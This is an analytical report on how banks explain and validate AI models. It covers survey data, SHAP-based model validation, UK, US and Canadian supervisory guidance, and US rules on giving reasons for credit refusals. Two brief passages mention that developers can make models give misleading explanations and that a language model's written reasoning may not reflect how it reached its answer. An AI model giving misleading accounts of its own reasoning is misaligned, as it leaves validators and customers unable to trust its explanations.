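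In 2024 bought systems were only slightly more likely than in-house ones to be high-materiality, but by 2026 the difference was large. Suppliers provided 39% of all systems but 53% of the high-materiality ones. About 9.5% of bought systems were high-materiality, compared with 5.4% of in-house ones. A few firms could have caused much of this change, because the ten firms with the most systems held 43% of all systems in the survey. If one large bank replaced its own fraud models with a supplier's, or changed how it rates materiality, the national percentages would shift.

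A bank can sometimes explain a bought model without the supplier's code. LIME, counterfactual explanations and the general version of SHAP only require the bank to submit altered cases and read the outputs. If the supplier allows this, the bank can calculate Shapley values for a bought credit score much as it would for its own. Without the supplier's training data, it would probably use its own customers as the baseline, which could change which inputs appear to matter most. If the supplier sends only a score and a list of reasons, the bank cannot check the reasons. Banks in both positions could truthfully say that they rely on vendor assurance, so the 81% figure does not show how many cannot check the explanations they receive.

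When the regulators asked what made AI hard to govern, 54% of respondents cited applying model risk management principles to vendors' models, and 49% cited overseeing systems that third parties provide or influence. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI for 34%, compared with 40% for security and resilience. Banks may therefore be more likely to reject a supplier over weak security than over limited transparency.

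In 2022 some firms already could not say what type of model an application used, because a supplier had built it. By 2024 suppliers provided 64% of AI use cases in risk and compliance, one of the areas where high-materiality uses were most common. The three most-used model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. If many lenders use the same opaque model, they may share the same undetected fault, and an applicant refused by one lender could be refused by the next for the same reason.

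Under the UK's newest rules for technology suppliers, the Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. Regulators can now oversee these companies directly, but only for the resilience of their services, such as whether an outage could disrupt thousands of firms. A bank that buys a credit model remains responsible for its own checks, and this oversight does not help it find out why the model rejected an applicant.

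techUK, a trade body, argues that UK finance can depend on outside technology as long as firms keep control and a choice of suppliers. For explanations, control would have to include access to the model, or at least the right to test it. The 24% figure suggests that most firms have not turned their contracts into that kind of knowledge.

### Pilots and systems in service

Some surveys count a firm as an AI adopter even if it has only run trials. The UK's 2022 survey instead counted the applications at each of five stages. Firms had deployed 65% of their applications across a considerable share of the business and rated another 14% as critical to their business area. About 10% were still at the experimental or research stage, which leaves roughly 11% in pilots. Lending was relatively advanced. Firms rated 34% of AI applications for credit as critical, and non-bank lenders rated 42% of all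 their AI applications that way. The 2024 report has no comparable breakdown, so it does not show whether firms applied their explanation methods to pilots or to deployed systems.

Pilots are much more prominent worldwide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organisations surveyed online between October 2025 and January 2026: 203 fintech companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. The centre recruited them through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn, so people with an interest in AI may have been more likely to take part. Small firms, with fewer than 50 employees, made up 37% of the financial firms in the sample.

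The financial firms placed themselves at one of five levels:

| Level of AI adoption | Fintech companies | Traditional institutions | All financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited or none | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Exploring | 12% | 21% | 16% |
| Piloting | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Scaling | 28% | 24% | 26% |
| Transforming | 19% | 6% | 14% |

The report's headline figure, that 81% of financial firms are adopting AI, is the sum of the last three rows. About half of those firms had not moved beyond pilots. Among traditional institutions, which include the established banks, 74% were adopting AI by this definition, but only 30% had moved beyond pilots.

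These results are compatible with the UK figures from 2022, because the Cambridge team classified firms and the UK regulators classified applications. A bank with 30 fraud models in daily use and a cautious programme for generative AI might describe itself as piloting AI. But the Cambridge results for particular uses also suggest that firms were cautious. Some 54% were at least piloting AI for modelling credit risk, and 57% for detecting fraud. Only software development and fraud detection had relatively high rates of full deployment, while the other uses, including credit risk, were mostly still in pilots or development.

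Half of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey had adopted explainable AI methods. This is well below the 81% in the UK survey, but the bases may differ. The UK figure excludes firms that do not use AI, and as a share of all 118 respondents it would be about 61%. If the Cambridge figure covers all financial firms, and only those at the pilot stage or beyond use explanation methods, it is equivalent to about 62% of AI adopters. The gap between the surveys is then 11 percentage points among all firms and 19 among AI adopters. The remaining gap may reflect the many small firms in the Cambridge sample, its greater number of pilots, or different wording. The surveys therefore do not show that the use of explanation methods fell from 81% to 50% between 2024 and 2026.

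The reasons for an AI system's decision matter most when no person reviews it. In the UK in 2024, 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions fully autonomously. Agents have not changed this much so far. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full 2026 questionnaire had deployed agents, but mainly to support decisions by staff. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. For each of several sensitive activities, such as making trades or approving outcomes for customers, no more than 9% used agents or planned to within a year. In most UK firms, then, an employee is still involved before an agent's output affects a customer, and could in principle read an explanation first.

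### Bankers' attitudes to opaque models

FT Longitude, a research company in the Financial Times group, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 63% of the executives would consider a less transparent model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than one they could explain. Ten percent said that AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their bank, and 76% expected this within five years.

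SAS and Microsoft sponsored the research. Both sell AI products to banks, and SAS also sells software for managing models. They stand to gain if banks expect to automate more decisions and worry that their own controls are inadequate, and the published findings support both views. The choice of questions and headlines therefore deserves some suspicion, though this does not make the answers false.

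The headline of *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) continues "even if they can't explain them". This combines two separate findings, that 76% of executives expect autonomous decisions and that 63% would consider opaque models. At least 39% must hold both views, but the share need not be much larger. The 63% also did not say that they would use an opaque model to refuse loans. An executive might accept one for managing the bank's cash, where no customer expects an explanation, but reject one for credit decisions.

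The finding also rests on the assumption that the opaque model performs better. If Rudin is right that an interpretable model can usually match it on tabular data such as loan records, many of these executives would be giving up transparency for little gain in performance. The survey shows what they would do if they believed there was a trade-off. Suppliers of opaque products have a strong incentive to encourage that belief.

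The Cambridge survey also found limited concern among financial firms, with only 37% worried about opacity as an operational risk, while 56% of regulators named it among the top risks. The 37% and FT Longitude's 63% come from different people answering different questions, so it is a coincidence that they add up to 100%. Most regulators (79%) rated explainability as critical or important to their own objectives. Regulators were also more likely than industry to place the main responsibility for AI on the regulated institution: 38% did, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors. More than a third of firms preferred to settle responsibility case by case, which could leave a refused applicant unsure where to complain when a supplier's model was at fault.

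In the FT Longitude survey, 77% of executives cited regulatory or compliance concerns as a reason for limiting autonomous decisions, and 79% cited a lack of trust in their data. Where the law requires reasons for a refusal, customers may still get an explanation even if executives are willing to accept an opaque system.

Bankers also reported gaps in their oversight of AI. Some 92% said at least one AI model in their bank ran outside the formal governance framework, and on average they put the share of such models at 20%. A bank may have no routine occasion to ask for an explanation of these models. Only 18% said their governance processes for AI models were fully operational and embedded. The UK's 2026 results show a similar gap between policy and practice. Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, principles or standards, but only about half reported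 ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

### How many systems, for whom and how well

FT Longitude's 20% is a share of models, though it rests on executives' estimates. There is no equivalent figure for explanations. In 2024 the UK regulators asked firms to count their use cases by business area, materiality and supplier, but they published explanation methods only as shares of firms. If firms had also counted the systems they explained, the regulators could have reported how many high-materiality credit models had explanations, and how many of those models lenders had bought.

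The share of firms using explanation methods can be much higher than the share of AI systems with explanations. In 2026, about 169 firms used AI, and ten of them held 43% of the systems. In the extreme case where those ten explained none of their systems and the other firms explained all of theirs, 94% of firms would use explanation methods, but 43% of systems would have no explanation.

The surveys only hint at who reads the explanations. The 2022 questionnaire listed explanation tools among validation techniques, which directed attention to internal checkers. In 2024, 72% of firms using or planning to use AI held executives accountable for it, 64% held developers and data scientists accountable, and 57% held business users accountable. These figures do not identify the readers, since an accountable executive may never see a Shapley value and a loan officer with no formal accountability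 may see one on every case. Interviews suggest that most explanations stay inside the firm, but the surveys do not show how many reach customers.

The quality of the explanations is just as uncertain. In 2024, firms most often monitored their models using accuracy and related statistics (88%), operational efficiency (74%) and robustness (72%). These measures assess the model or its benefits, and a model can do well on them while its explanations are wrong. A bank counts towards the 81% even if its SHAP software lists different reasons for the same refusal on each run. Using three methods is a safeguard only if someone compares their results and investigates disagreements.

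Using explanation tools takes skill, and the vendors in the Cambridge survey judged that more than half of their clients had little or no expertise in it. Vendors may underestimate their clients, especially if they sell that expertise, but they have some basis for judging because they see the questions that banks ask before buying a model. A bank that cannot interpret a Shapley value is unlikely to notice when the supplier's explanation is wrong.

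## How banks check their own models

Banks were checking statistical models long before the term "explainable AI" was in use, because a lender that misjudges who will repay can lose a great deal of money. In model validation, staff who did not build the model do this checking. A validator has a duty to question a SHAP chart and can often stop the model from going into service, whereas most other readers can only accept or ignore the chart.

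### From first draft to daily use

For the lender whose model adds up several hundred decision trees and refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 20%, validation typically starts with documentation, though banks divide the work differently. The developers write down what the model is for, which past loans they trained it on, what they assumed and where they expect it to fail. They also enter it in the bank's inventory of models with a risk rating, which determines how thorough the later checks will be. The documentation includes explanations as evidence, usually a global ranking of inputs and Shapley values for some sample applicants. The validator needs the settings as well as the charts, because without the baseline nobody can reproduce a Shapley value or tell whether another reasonable baseline would have put income above debt.

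Next, the validator asks whether the design makes sense, which US regulators call conceptual soundness. In a scorecard, a validator can see at once if a missed payment improves an applicant's score. Several hundred trees offer no such line to read, and no theory of lending lies behind them. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US regulators accept that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than a review of the theory. A validator reading the explanations of a credit model might look for patterns like these:

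| Pattern in the explanation | Possible fault | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income raises the predicted risk | Wrong data, or another input that moves with income | Change only the income in real cases and watch the score |
| Postcode ranks near the top | Postcode stands in for ethnicity or another forbidden input | Retrain without postcode and compare the results |
| The number of reminder letters ranks first | The lender sent the letters after the loan went wrong, so a new applicant has none | Check when staff recorded each value |
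| The reasons for one refusal change between runs | The SHAP software used too small a sample | Repeat with more background cases |

The third column matters most, because the explanation itself may be wrong. The validator also compares predictions with outcomes. Among 1,000 past borrowers with a predicted default risk of about 10%, roughly 100 should have defaulted. This check requires no explanation method, but a model can pass it while relying on a forbidden input.

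Independent staff then challenge the developers' choices. US regulators call this "effective challenge" and expect the challengers to have enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. A validator learns more by picking new applicants and recomputing their Shapley values than by reviewing the applicants the developers selected. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, cites research showing that developers can manipulate black-box models to give misleading explanations. Challengers may also build a simple scorecard for comparison. If it predicts almost as well, the developers have to explain why the bank needs the tree-based model.

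A committee or senior manager approves the model, rejects it, or sets conditions, such as having a loan officer review every applicant who scores between 18% and 22%. When a business need is urgent, the US guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on the model or closer monitoring. Few of the people who approve models are statisticians, so the validator has to explain the charts in plain language, including what drives the score and where it is unreliable.

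Banks monitor a model for as long as they use it. Checking loan predictions against outcomes is slow, because a borrower may take a year or more to default. Attributions can reveal some problems sooner. If income usually moves refused applicants' scores by about nine points and this drops to two in a single week, a data feed may have broken. Banks get faster feedback on fraud models, since customers report stolen money within days or weeks, but they may never learn whether a payment they blocked was legitimate. Fraudsters also change their methods, so a ranking of inputs by importance can go out of date quickly.

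When analysts see explanations beside the fraud score, a thorough validation would also test the analysts' decisions. In the experiment described earlier, some Shapley values gave fraud analysts unwarranted confidence, which a check of the model alone would have missed.

### What supervisors ask for

From April 2011, the main US guidance on model risk management was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC sent to its banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

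SR 26-2 still covers conceptual soundness, comparison with outcomes, monitoring and effective challenge, but it leaves banks a lot of freedom. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They judge validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' position in the organisation. The guidance gives interpretability measures only as one example of how to test a model's design, so a bank could follow it by comparing models, without running SHAP.

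The three countries' texts differ in how directly they deal with explanations:

| Guidance | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, United States | Current since April 2026, not binding | Interpretability measures are one way to test a model's design |
| SS1/23, United Kingdom | In effect since May 2024 | A lack of explainability counts towards a model's complexity, which affects its risk rating |
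| E-23, Canada | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | The 2023 draft expected validators to ensure that the relevant people could understand the model |

SS1/23, issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. By this definition, a correct SHAP chart that only a data scientist can read adds little to a model's explainability. The Bank of England's *FS2/23*, a summary of responses to a consultation on AI, reports that respondents found the proposed principles sufficient for AI models but wanted some areas strengthened or clarified. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of E-23 in September 2025, giving firms more than a year and a half to prepare.

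Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that rules of this kind create the strongest demand for explanation where models are hardest to explain. Supervisors want stricter checks for riskier models, and a model's complexity adds to its risk.

Models from outside suppliers are even harder to check. Firms in the UK survey said they understood these models much less well than their own, and a supplier may refuse to reveal its code or training data. For such models, SR 11-7 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models. Japan's supervisor accepts that validators may have to work from the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter, and says a firm must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Read literally, this would rule out commercial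 language models for almost any use the standard covers.

### When a less explainable model might be acceptable

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should sometimes accept a model that falls short of their explainability standards. Their paper presents their own views, not BIS policy, but two of its proposals would give validators something specific to test.

The milder proposal, which draws on work by the European Banking Authority (EBA), would have developers justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much better it performs in a variety of scenarios. Suppose 500 of a lender's 10,000 past loans went bad. If the trees would have flagged 400 of these and a scorecard 390, with the same number of refusals overall, the gain is too small to justify a model that nobody can read. If the scorecard would have flagged only 250, the developers would have a much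 stronger case.

The bolder proposal is a waiver. A bank could use a model that does not fully meet the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and supervisors would take into account how risky the use was. In return, the bank would adopt safeguards:

- It would test often, sometimes through outside parties, whether the model gives stable and repeatable outputs.
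- It would monitor the outputs continuously and strengthen its data controls and human oversight.
- It would install circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions.
- For uses that could seriously harm customers or the bank, it would be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

These safeguards limit the damage from a bad model, but they do not replace an explanation. A model that penalises a postcode will do so consistently, so repeating the same test will not reveal the bias. A circuit breaker responds to a visible sign of trouble, such as a sudden jump in refusals, and a bias present from the start would not produce one.

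The case for waivers also assumes that the complex model predicts more accurately. Rudin disputes this for tabular data, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite a report in which OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a research body, say that complex models are not always more accurate. The comparison is also least reliable for recessions, when accuracy matters most. A model can beat a scorecard on loans from ten good years because it relies on a pattern that disappears in a recession. Testing it on very different inputs, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest, would catch some of these failures. But the developers would have to guess what the next recession will look like, whereas a validator who could read the model might spot the fragile pattern.

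Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must hold to absorb losses. A model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold too little. They suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of lending, or setting a higher output floor, a minimum based on the regulator's standard formula. The international Basel III rules set the floor at 72.5% of the formula's result. If the formula gives £100 million and the bank's model gives £60 million, the bank must hold roughly £72.5 million. A floor of 85% for opaque models would raise this to £85 million, so the bank would gain less from a model that underestimated risk.

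### What finance staff put first

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) describes what bank staff do in practice, rather than what guidance says they should do. It draws on interviews with twenty people, held between April and November 2025. The participants included executives, developers and regulators, and came from banks, AI suppliers, electronic money firms and consultancies. Each had worked with an AI system in finance for at least six months. The researchers found them through their own network, social media and referrals, and most of the institutions were European.

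Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance and then explained the order. Evite and colleagues used the rankings to prompt discussion and did not analyse them statistically, so the study gives no percentages for each choice. They conclude that accuracy and compliance are preconditions for using a system, while ease of understanding determines whether staff adopt it. Cost and speed are lower priorities but can still stop a project.

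The participants' reasons are more useful than their rankings. One participant put compliance first because it was "a given". Another put it last because the tool was a prototype that already restricted the information it gave out. A third ranked accuracy low because the models the bank permitted were so stable that accuracy was a "solved problem". A low rank could therefore mean that the bank had already dealt with the issue.

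The ranking also divides explanation between two criteria, ease of understanding and compliance. "Ease of understanding" meant that decision-makers could follow the reasons for an output. But a consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability would not get approval, which makes explanation part of compliance too. Another participant said that explainability was mostly for the regulator. Someone who ranked compliance first and ease of understanding fourth might therefore still insist on a technical explanation for the auditors.

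One participant, a data scientist, had built a credit model for a bank in Asia, with inputs such as cash machine use and how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The business team could not follow the model's SHAP plots because they were used to regression coefficients, which give one fixed weight per input. The data scientist therefore sorted the inputs by hand into those that raised the score steadily, those that lowered it, and those with a more complicated effect. This made the model easier to discuss, but the third group probably contained the inputs that most needed checking. The participant credited such models with a 40% increase in the bank's credit card customers. Growth alone does not show that the model judged risk well, since a lender can grow by approving more people.

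Other participants described routine checks. One bank reviewed its models every quarter using standard error measures, partly to catch drops in the quality of the input data. A consultant matched the detail of each explanation to its reader. A customer might learn only that their balance was too low, while a developer or auditor could trace the steps that led to that result. Counterfactual explanations could take a lot of computation for large models, because each one requires a long search.

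Two participants said that the European Central Bank and the EBA do not allow black-box models in decision-making. This may reflect their own experience of supervision, but it is doubtful as a general rule. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk, and that banks surveyed by the EBA used counterfactuals and other methods to explain such models. Some machine-learning models are not black boxes, so the two accounts may be partly compatible. A participant in one Asian market, by contrast, said that regulators there hardly asked how models worked.

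The UK's FCA has a wider view of practice than any set of interviews. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practices and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry, and the AI Lab, where firms try out systems with its support. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by Latham & Watkins, lists the main areas as the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Dependence on suppliers is the most relevant issue for validation. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA sees a risk that firms rely too heavily on the companies that provide their AI. A bank that accepts a supplier's test results instead of running its own tests loses the independent check that validation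 is meant to provide.

Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, they warn of enforcement after the FCA found failings at more than 200 financial firms. That number covers the use of AI in general, so it doesn't measure how many firms validate or explain their models badly. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA is applying its existing rules rather than writing new ones for AI, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, so firms have to work out much of the detail from examples like these.

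### Why language models need different evidence

Shapley values suit loan applications because every applicant's data has the same named columns. A validator can average the effect of income over 10,000 people and get a meaningful result. Averaging by word position doesn't work for customers' letters, because the fifteenth word may be "payment" in one and "Tuesday" in the next.

Text also lacks a natural baseline. A lender can replace an applicant's income with a typical one, but there is no typical word to replace "not" in "I did not authorise this payment". Deleting the word reverses the meaning, and deleting several others leaves a sentence that no customer would write. The number of combinations also rises from about a million for twenty columns to about 10⁶⁰ for a letter of 200 words, which is too many to test. Even with sampling, each combination requires another run of a large and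 costly model.

Shapley values divide the credit model's single output among its inputs. This is harder to do for a language model, which generates a paragraph word by word, each partly at random and based on the words before it. A bank can calculate attributions for a single choice, such as whether a letter is a complaint, but a full answer would need a separate set for every word. Even those would show only the influence of the prompt, and much of what the model writes comes from its training. The bank usually does not know what the training data contained.

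Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the reasoning a language model writes out may sound human but not reflect how it reached its answer. They also describe attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic used to partly trace the internal steps of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. These graphs come closer to a real explanation, but a bank would need access to the model's internals to produce them, and suppliers of closed models do not normally give that access.

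Some banks use language models to put Shapley values into plain words, as one of Evite and colleagues' participants did. The text may misdescribe the Shapley values, which may themselves misdescribe the credit model. Staff can check the text against the values, and another participant stressed that they have to keep doing so by hand.

For the language models themselves, banks rely mostly on evidence about outputs:

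| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | A document supports the answer | Whether the model used that document |
| Logs | What the user asked, what the model answered and who acted on it | Why the model gave that answer |
| Output tests | How often the model is right on a set of test questions | How it handles questions unlike those in the test |
| Human sign-off | A named person accepted the result | Whether that person would have noticed a mistake |

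A participant who worked on systems for answering questions from documents wanted proof that each answer "really, really comes from the source". The team used software to compare the answers with the original text, but a match doesn't prove that the model took the answer from that text. Suppose an assistant tells a bank employee that customers may pause their mortgage payments for three months, and cites the bank's policy, which does say three months. The answer passes, but the model may have learned "three months" from other banks' websites during training and added the citation because the policy happened to match.

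To check whether the assistant relied on the policy, the bank can change the period from three months to two in a test copy and ask again. If the assistant still answers three, it was not relying on the policy and will mislead staff when the real policy changes. If it answers two, the bank has evidence that the model depends on the policy, at least for that question. The bank could not have learned this by comparing the answer with the source.

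Evidence about outputs may be enough for an internal assistant, because the employee can check the answer against the policy. But a lender cannot look up whether an applicant would have repaid, and if it refuses the loan, it never finds out. The reasons for the score are then among the few things anyone can check.

The US guidance SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its own governance. The accounting firm KPMG says the agencies plan to request information about such models. Much depends on human sign-off, and the person signing needs enough time and knowledge to do it well. One participant in the finance interviews said that financial crime investigators had to clear their cases within one to three days.

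## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its reasons in an adverse action notice, whatever kind of model it used. This requirement makes consumer credit the clearest case in finance of an explanation reaching the person affected. A bank's validators may study charts covering hundreds of inputs, but the applicant usually gets a letter with up to four short phrases, such as "length of employment".

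### What the lender must tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Regulation B, which sets out the details, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), which wrote the regulation at the time, a lender that refuses credit can comply either by stating its reasons without being asked or by telling applicants that they have a right to request them.

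The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Regulation B rules out two evasive answers, that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards and that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer regulator, publishes an official commentary on these rules. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* includes several points that matter for scoring models:

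- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender must give the real reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.

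The last point makes the notice much less useful. An applicant who reads "length of residence" can check that the lender has the right address history, but cannot tell how many more years would have been enough.

The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy, not list Shapley values from the credit model. If a loan officer reviews every applicant whose predicted risk of default is between 18% and 22%, and refuses one of them, the notice must draw on both the model and the officer's review.

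If the lender used a credit report, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to identify the company that supplied the report. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if the number of credit checks is one of them. These factors do not replace the reasons required under ECOA. The lender's own model may have based the refusal on something else, so one letter can contain two different lists that are both correct.

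### The circulars on complex algorithms and the law in December 2026

Regulation B does not mention machine learning, but the CFPB issued two circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the existing rules applied to it. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, Circular 2022-03 covered creditors that use complex algorithms in any aspect of their credit decisions. The CFPB held that these creditors had to give applicants reasons as specific as any other lender's, even if their models were opaque. In a footnote that Blattner and Spiess (2023) highlight in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the CFPB told lenders to validate the accuracy of post-hoc explanation methods, but it did not specify how.

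Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons for a lender to tick. Under Circular 2023-03, a lender could not tick the closest one if its real reason was more specific. For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have had to write more than "purchasing history".

Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* says they were among 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew together because it no longer wanted to issue guidance. The CFPB did not dispute the content of any of them in its notice, and it planned to review whether to reinstate some.

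The Act and the regulation impose the duty to give reasons, and neither has an exception for complex models. The duty does not depend on the circulars, so a lender that refuses someone credit because of a boosted-tree model must still give that person specific and accurate reasons. However, lenders and applicants no longer have the regulator's official interpretation of how the duty applies to such models.

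The CFPB has also changed Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, none of them to the statement of reasons. They narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, make it almost impossible for for-profit lenders to run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and state that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

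The change on disparate impact limits what an applicant can do with an accurate reason. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) covers a Federal Reserve warning that using rent and employment records can lead to unfair lending. Suppose a notice gives "rental history" as the reason, and this input mostly screens out one ethnic group. Under the new rule, the applicant could not base an ECOA claim on that effect alone. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a related complaint from the campaign group Better Markets that the OCC's AI framework ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

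Colorado is moving in the opposite direction. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). Seeing the data helps applicants who suspect an error, because a wrong figure is easier to spot there than behind a phrase like "credit history". But a full list of data does not show which items affected the decision, so applicants will still need the reasons that federal law requires.

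### How a lender calculates the reasons for a simple score

Suppose a lender uses a linear score with three factors. The score loses 0.6 points for each percentage point of credit utilisation, the share of an applicant's credit limits in use. It gains 5 points for each year of credit history and loses 8 for each recent inquiry, a check that a lender makes when someone applies for credit. One refused applicant has 60% utilisation, 4 years of history and 4 recent inquiries.

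To find the principal reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with those of other people. Against the average of all applicants, the shortfall on utilisation is 0.6 × (60 − 30) = 18 points. The lender could also use applicants who scored just above the pass mark:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall in points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall in points |
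|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 60% | 30% | 18 | 45% | 9 |
| Length of history | 4 years | 6 years | 10 | 9 years | 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 24 |
| Total | | | 36 | | 58 |

This person's main problem is high credit utilisation when compared with all applicants, but a short credit history when compared with those who narrowly passed. Utilisation ranks last in the second comparison because the people who narrowly passed also use more of their credit than the average applicant. They make up for it with long credit histories and few inquiries.

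The commentary to Regulation B allows a lender to choose its reasons for refusing credit by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The average can be that of people at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or that of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method with results "substantially similar" to either. Two lenders can therefore give the same applicant, with the same score, different reasons and both comply.

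The choice of method makes little difference if the notice lists all three factors, but it matters if the notice leaves some out. A lender that gave only two reasons would name utilisation and history under one method, and history and inquiries under the other.

The comparison with people who narrowly passed is more useful to the applicant, because it measures the distance to approval. An applicant who read "credit utilisation" might pay off every card. That would gain 36 points, but the applicant is 58 points below the people who narrowly passed, so the lender would probably refuse again. Waiting as well until the four inquiries no longer counted as recent would gain another 32 points, which would be enough. The comparison with all applicants measures how this applicant differs from a typical one.

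### Extending the method to boosted trees

A gradient-boosted model has no fixed number of points per inquiry. One more inquiry might raise the predicted risk a lot for a person with two years of credit history and hardly at all for a person with twenty. Lenders can use Shapley values instead. In a linear score, the order in which the inputs change makes no difference, so the Shapley values are exactly the shortfalls in the table. For boosted trees, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

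1. The lender chooses a comparison group, such as approved applicants just under its risk limit.
2. SHAP software divides the gap between the refused applicant's predicted risk and the group's average among the inputs.
3. The lender keeps the inputs that raised the risk and ranks them by size.
4. It translates the top inputs into reason codes, the standard phrases that appear on the notice.

Step 1 is again the choice of baseline, which can reorder the reasons as it did for the linear score. The commentary is less helpful here because it refers to an applicant's score on each factor. A scorecard provides those scores, but a boosted-tree model has none until someone chooses an attribution method. A lender can hardly show that its SHAP results are "substantially similar" to those of an older calculation that it cannot perform on the same model.

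Step 4 loses a lot of detail, since a hundred or a thousand inputs may end up in four phrases. Blattner and Spiess explain that lenders often automate the translation, but that the categories reflect the lenders' own judgement. Broad phrases are easier for consumers to understand, reduce legal uncertainty, and do not reveal how the lender assesses risk.

### Inputs that move together

Credit data contain many nearly duplicate variables, and these can change the reasons for a refusal even when the model's decision stays the same. Suppose the lender changes the linear score to deduct 0.3 points for each percentage point of this month's utilisation and 0.3 for each percentage point of last month's. The refused applicant was at 60% in both months, and the average applicant was at 30%. The applicant's total score is unchanged, but the 18 points for utilisation are now split into 9 and 9, so history,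 with 10 points, becomes the main reason.

If the lender adds related inputs together before ranking them, utilisation returns to first place with 18 points. A lender that picks the top inputs before grouping them may drop part of the largest group. In a boosted-tree model, the training procedure may use either of two near-identical inputs at a given branch, so retraining on slightly different data can move points from one to the other and reorder the list.

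SHAP software can also create impossible cases, as shuffling a column does. For example, if it replaces an applicant's highest utilisation of the year with a typical 40% but keeps the average at 60%, the average is higher than the maximum.

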